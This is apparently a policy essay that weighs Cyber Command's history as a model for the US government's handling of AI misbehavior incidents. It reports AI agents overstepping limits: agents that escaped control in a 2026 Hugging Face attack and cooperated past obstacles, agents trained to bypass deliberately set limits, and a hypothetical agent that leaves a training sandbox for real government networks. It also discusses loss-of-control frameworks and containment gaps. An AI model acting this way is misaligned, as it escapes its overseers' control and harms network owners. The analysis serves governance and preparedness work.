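Researchers who look to history for lessons about AI often choose nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software and so hard to monitor, that companies build it, that it changes very quickly, and that people disagree about its dangers in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. One of the 43 works, a 2017 study by Allen and Chan, also examines how the US government managed aerospace, cyber and biotechnology.

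Hatz thinks a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ a lot. It can supply concepts, help people avoid arrangements that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Learning that an old solution would not suit AI is also useful. But she notes, as other scholars have, that a single case cannot show which conditions mattered, because nobody can rerun history with a different decision.

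That limit applies to Cyber Command as well. Choosing Cyber Command as the model also biases the comparison, because it survived. The Air Force's 609th squadron and the Army's career field for information operations were responses to similar problems, and both closed. Even a successful copy of Cyber Command might disappoint, since the original still lacks enough trained people 16 years after it opened.

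### The conditions compared

The comparisons with Cyber Command here are inferences from the two histories, except where a sentence or the table names a source. Published work mostly supports the AI side of these comparisons. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies decide for themselves how much access to give government testers.

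| Condition | Military networks, 1997–2010 | AI misbehavior, late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the systems at risk | The Defense Department | Companies own the models, and many others own the networks a model might enter | Inference; Hatz reports a similar contrast with nuclear technology |
| Whether harm falls on the institution that must change | Mostly yes | Mostly no | Inference |
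| Foreign opponent | Often suspected | Not required | Inference |
| Technical expertise | NSA, inside the department | A few AI companies | AI half from CNAS |
| Who can give orders | The Secretary of Defense | No official has clear authority over developers | Inference; Wasil and colleagues on voluntary access |
| Senior patron | Robert Gates | President Trump and Jay Clayton, whose main stated aim is to stay ahead | Inference |
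| Time | Almost 13 years from exercise to command | Unknown, probably much less | Inference; Hatz on the speed of AI |

The most important difference is that the government does not own the AI developers. In 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a memo that required the military services to follow Cyber Command's directions. No cabinet secretary can give a private company such as Anthropic an order like that. The Defense Department signed the charter for its first cyber task force less than five months after deciding to create it, but giving anyone similar authority over AI developers would probably take an act of Congress.

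Another difference is that the victims of AI misbehavior in 2026 couldn't fix its cause. When Agent.btz got into the Defense Department's classified networks, the department had to fix them itself. The victims in 2026 included Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police, but only the developers could change how their models behaved. The developers were affected too, since OpenAI paused its training, and they have reputations to protect. But a company can lose more by falling behind a competitor than by letting its models waste police time.

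Having a foreign opponent helped those who argued for central command. Solar Sunrise alarmed the Pentagon partly because the intruders might have been Iraqi. AI can misbehave without an opponent, and China, the foreign country Washington worries about most, matters mainly as a competitor in building AI. Trump has cited that competition as a reason to avoid strict rules.

China could also be a reason to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The year before, Wasil and colleagues had found no AI risks in the U.S. government's National Preparedness Report. The listing gives Chinese officials a reason to write plans, though it does not prove that anyone there is ready.

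The Defense Department could build its command around NSA's experts, who already worked for the secretary. A government body for AI misbehavior would have to hire experts away from the AI companies or rely on help from the companies it was supposed to investigate. Cyber Command's dependence on NSA has caused friction for years, even though Cyber Command was never supposed to investigate NSA.

The problem has the attention of senior officials. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part in the task force. By comparison, the first network task force had a two-star general and 24 posts. But Gates wanted one commander for the networks, while Clayton's task force has a much wider purpose. It plans to consult consumers, religious organizations and many others,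 according to Fortune. Clayton is a patron for AI but not quite for controlling it, since the task force's stated aim is to keep the country in the lead. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

The Defense Department had time to create a task force, move it between commands, split it in two and put it back together. There may not be as much time with AI. In spring 2025, researchers at RAND wrote a fictional crisis, set in late 2025 or early 2026, in which AI agents escaped human control. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far milder than their story, but it came only a few months after the period they had chosen.

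### The case for a comparable path

A misbehaving AI agent on a network acts much like a human intruder. It looks for flaws, uses passwords it should not have and copies files. The people who hunt intruders can therefore find and remove it with their existing methods, even before they understand why it is there. This gives the security agencies a natural first role in dealing with AI misbehavior, as NSA's knowledge of foreign networks once gave it in cyberspace.

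Exercises could expose gaps in authority, as Eligible Receiver did in 1997. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of the RAND exercise. In each, 10 to 16 researchers and current or former officials played the President's senior security advisers for two hours. They first learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin had taken over vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

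Many players thought the government could not respond effectively. It had no plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, it would depend on network owners for information, and most of the people who understood the technology worked for private companies. The Joint Chiefs learned something similar from Eligible Receiver.

The RAND exercise is weaker evidence than Eligible Receiver, because its players only discussed an invented attack, while in Eligible Receiver NSA's red team got into real military computers. A closer equivalent for AI would release an agent into realistic copies of several agencies' networks without warning the staff, and measure how long the staff took to reach a developer who could switch it off. Both CNAS and Wasil and colleagues recommend regular exercises, though neither proposes this one.

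A temporary body can also become permanent. The 1998 task force began without a permanent home, and its successors eventually became a combatant command. The Super Intelligence Force's committee on reporting and response could similarly become a permanent office if the incidents continue. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies connect agents to more systems. If he is right, the incidents will continue after the Super Intelligence Force has finished its 120-day report.

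Smith and colleagues also think American policy on very advanced AI is more likely to develop through crises than through laws passed beforehand. The military history partly supports this view, but intrusions led to the most change when officials already had a plan. Officials would likewise need a proposal ready if another serious AI incident occurred.

### The case against it

Closing the hole that an intruder used usually solves most of a defender's problem. When an AI agent used the hole, closing it protects one network, but every other copy of the model may still behave the same way. The cause may lie in how the company trained it. If training rewards an agent for finishing a task and doesn't check how it did so, the agent can learn to bypass obstacles, including limits that somebody set on purpose. Cyber Command could remove the agent from many networks, but that would not make the model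 safer, because only the developer can change its training and test the result.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that the right response depends on the type of incident. He separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human authority, from accidental loss of control, which arises from the way systems are built and connected. Because an adversary adapts to whatever the defenders do, he recommends measures that escalate, up to shutting down networks or even power supplies. For accidents, which stop when somebody breaks the connection that sustains them, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cutoffs like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. He thinks circuit-breakers are possible now with fairly little political difficulty, while escalation needs authority at the level of national security.

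Gruetzemacher's framework is for catastrophes in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and nothing in 2026 came close. But the distinction helps with smaller incidents too. A military command is suited to an opponent who adapts. Most of the 2026 cases called for the simplest measures on his list, such as isolated test environments, automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve the next step, which developers have to build into their own systems. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify, because the agents had no known goal of escaping human control but cooperated to get past obstacles. He accepts that the two types can overlap.

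The military's authority inside the United States is also limited. During the argument over Gladiator Phoenix, other departments resisted letting the military defend private networks, and the wider freedom it gained in 2018 was mainly for acting against foreign opponents. Federal law generally bars the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless Congress authorizes it. A misbehaving AI agent would probably be running in an American company's data center, which is among the hardest places for Cyber Command to act.

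Finally, a security body may treat AI escapes as break-ins without addressing their causes. The Justice Department's new task force shows how this can happen, because its enforcement plans assume that somebody has broken the law. The first network task force similarly left much of the work of closing known security holes to others.

This outcome is avoidable. NSA helped write the October 2026 guidance, which treats control incidents separately from ordinary cyberattacks. But in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not contain an AI system that has escaped control. They also found that detection relies heavily on developers and that there is no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

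### An agent in the agencies' networks

Suppose that in February 2027 a night-shift analyst at the Energy Department notices an account trying old passwords on one server after another, never pausing for more than a few seconds. By the end of the week, the Agriculture Department and an Air Force logistics office have found similar activity. The Navy is sending ships to the western Pacific in a dispute with China, so the timing looks suspicious, as it did during Solar Sunrise.

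At this stage the agencies detect the problem themselves, and CISA connects the civilian cases. Each agency can remove the intruder from its own network. If one is slow, CISA can issue an emergency directive to civilian agencies, as it did after the SolarWinds intrusion, and Cyber Command can give orders to the Air Force office. The situation is much better than it was in early 1998. But nobody can change the model, because nobody knows which model it is or even whether the intruder is an AI model, since criminals and foreign spies also use programs that run around the clock.

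The President and his advisers must next decide how to treat the attack. NSA checks what it knows about Chinese hackers, while the FBI asks a judge for access to the rented servers that the traffic is coming from. In the RAND exercises, players found that some of the best responses to one culprit ruled out the best responses to another. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. They also identified steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

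In February 2027, the best evidence may be in a company's own records. A developer that searched its records for the Energy Department's server addresses might learn within an hour whether the agent was its own. But several companies have agents capable of this, and CISA can only ask them to look. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after they stopped. A company that suspects the agent is its own also has to consider the FTC's investigation and the likelihood of lawsuits before it calls the government.

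On the ninth day, one developer finds a match. An agent in a training exercise was supposed to search a simulated network for a file, but it got out through a misconfigured connection and kept searching on real networks. The company shuts the agent down, which works if the model was running only on the company's servers. The agencies still have to find the programs it left on government machines, which may still be active. If the agent had been running on an openly available model that a stranger had downloaded, the developer could not have switched it off. The FBI or a foreign police force would have had to find the computer it was running on.

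Gruetzemacher warns that ending containment before removing the threat could return the situation to where it started. In this case, the company alone decides when to restart the training. For a much worse emergency than this one, Wasil and colleagues would have the federal government halt development of the dangerous system and secure its weights, the files that hold what it has learned, within the first 48 hours. But no agency clearly has the power to order this, so officials would have to rely on persuasion or go to court.

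The developer then has to correct the cause. It may fix the connection within a day, but it could take months to work out why the agent treated other people's networks as part of its task. The company's outside auditor can check the new version, and so can government testers if the company agrees. Another developer may be training its agents in the same way, and nobody has a duty to tell that developer what went wrong.

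A task force like the one created in 1998 would help most in the first few days, by collecting reports and giving the President one account of what was happening. It would help much less with the restart and the retraining.

### Where the work could go

Cyber Command and NSA have the most experience finding capable intruders, and they work around the clock. They would be the obvious choice to respond if a foreign government stole a powerful model, or if an agent copied itself to servers abroad. NSA's security center can already receive developers' reports. But commanders want more cyber operations than the force can supply, and neither organization can tell a private company how to train its models. Their habit of secrecy would also make it harder for other developers to learn from an incident.

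CISA is better placed to work inside the United States. It has authority over civilian agencies' networks and knows the companies that run power and water systems. CNAS recommends that AI companies and experts help update CISA's instructions for responding to incidents, but the update would mostly help victims. CISA has also lost a large part of its workforce, and its expertise is in defending networks, not in explaining why a model acted as it did.

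CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed, to be the government's main source of technical expertise on AI and the lead agency for AI risks. The center already tests models, and companies may speak more freely to it because it does not punish them. But the lack of punishment also makes it weak in a crisis, since a company can stop cooperating. CNAS wants more money for the center and a White House plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary measures fail.

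An accident investigation board would suit the causes of AI misbehavior better than any security agency. It would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand evidence and publishes its findings, but does not regulate airlines. Hatz's review includes work that applies lessons from incident reporting in aviation and nuclear power to AI, and CNAS also calls for a way to review incidents afterwards. A board cannot stop an agent that is still running. It would need experts who could examine a company's most valuable secrets, as well as legal powers and some protection from politics. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to study major cyberattacks, could not compel anyone to provide evidence, and Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

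A new agency could in principle have every power that the others lack. Several works Hatz reviewed favor a single outside regulator with a clear mandate, like those for nuclear power and aviation. Wasil and colleagues propose something smaller: an emergency unit that would forecast dangerous AI abilities and alert national security officials, and government auditors stationed inside the companies.

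Creating a central body risks delay and bad design. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, argue that central bodies are slow to create and can be slow to adapt, that industry may find one body easier to capture than several, and that an ineffective one can block better efforts. They were writing about international organizations, which have to satisfy many governments, so a national agency may face less delay. They suggest expiry dates and periodic renegotiation to keep early mistakes from becoming permanent. Cyber Command's dual-hat arrangement had no expiry date, and Congress has since made it harder to end.

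The last option leaves the work with the developers and their outside auditors, as the White House accord does. Developers have the records, the experts and the ability to change the model, so every other option also depends on them. But this one lets the companies choose how much to find out about their own mistakes and when to tell others. CNAS argues that the private sector has neither the national security expertise nor the commercial incentive to manage these risks alone.

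The evidence for choosing among these options is thin. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts because it was still uncertain how well the legal and policy measures would work.

Dividing the work seems more sensible than giving all of it to one body. CISA could help victims, the center at NIST could test models, a board could investigate causes, and Cyber Command could act abroad. But this would leave several organizations to coordinate, which is how the Defense Department defended its networks before 1998. They would need an official who could require a developer to search its records, hand over the relevant ones, and keep a model switched off until someone outside the company had checked the repair. These powers are much narrower than a combatant command's, and a civilian could hold them. Without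 them, a task force could only make requests, as was once true of DISA.
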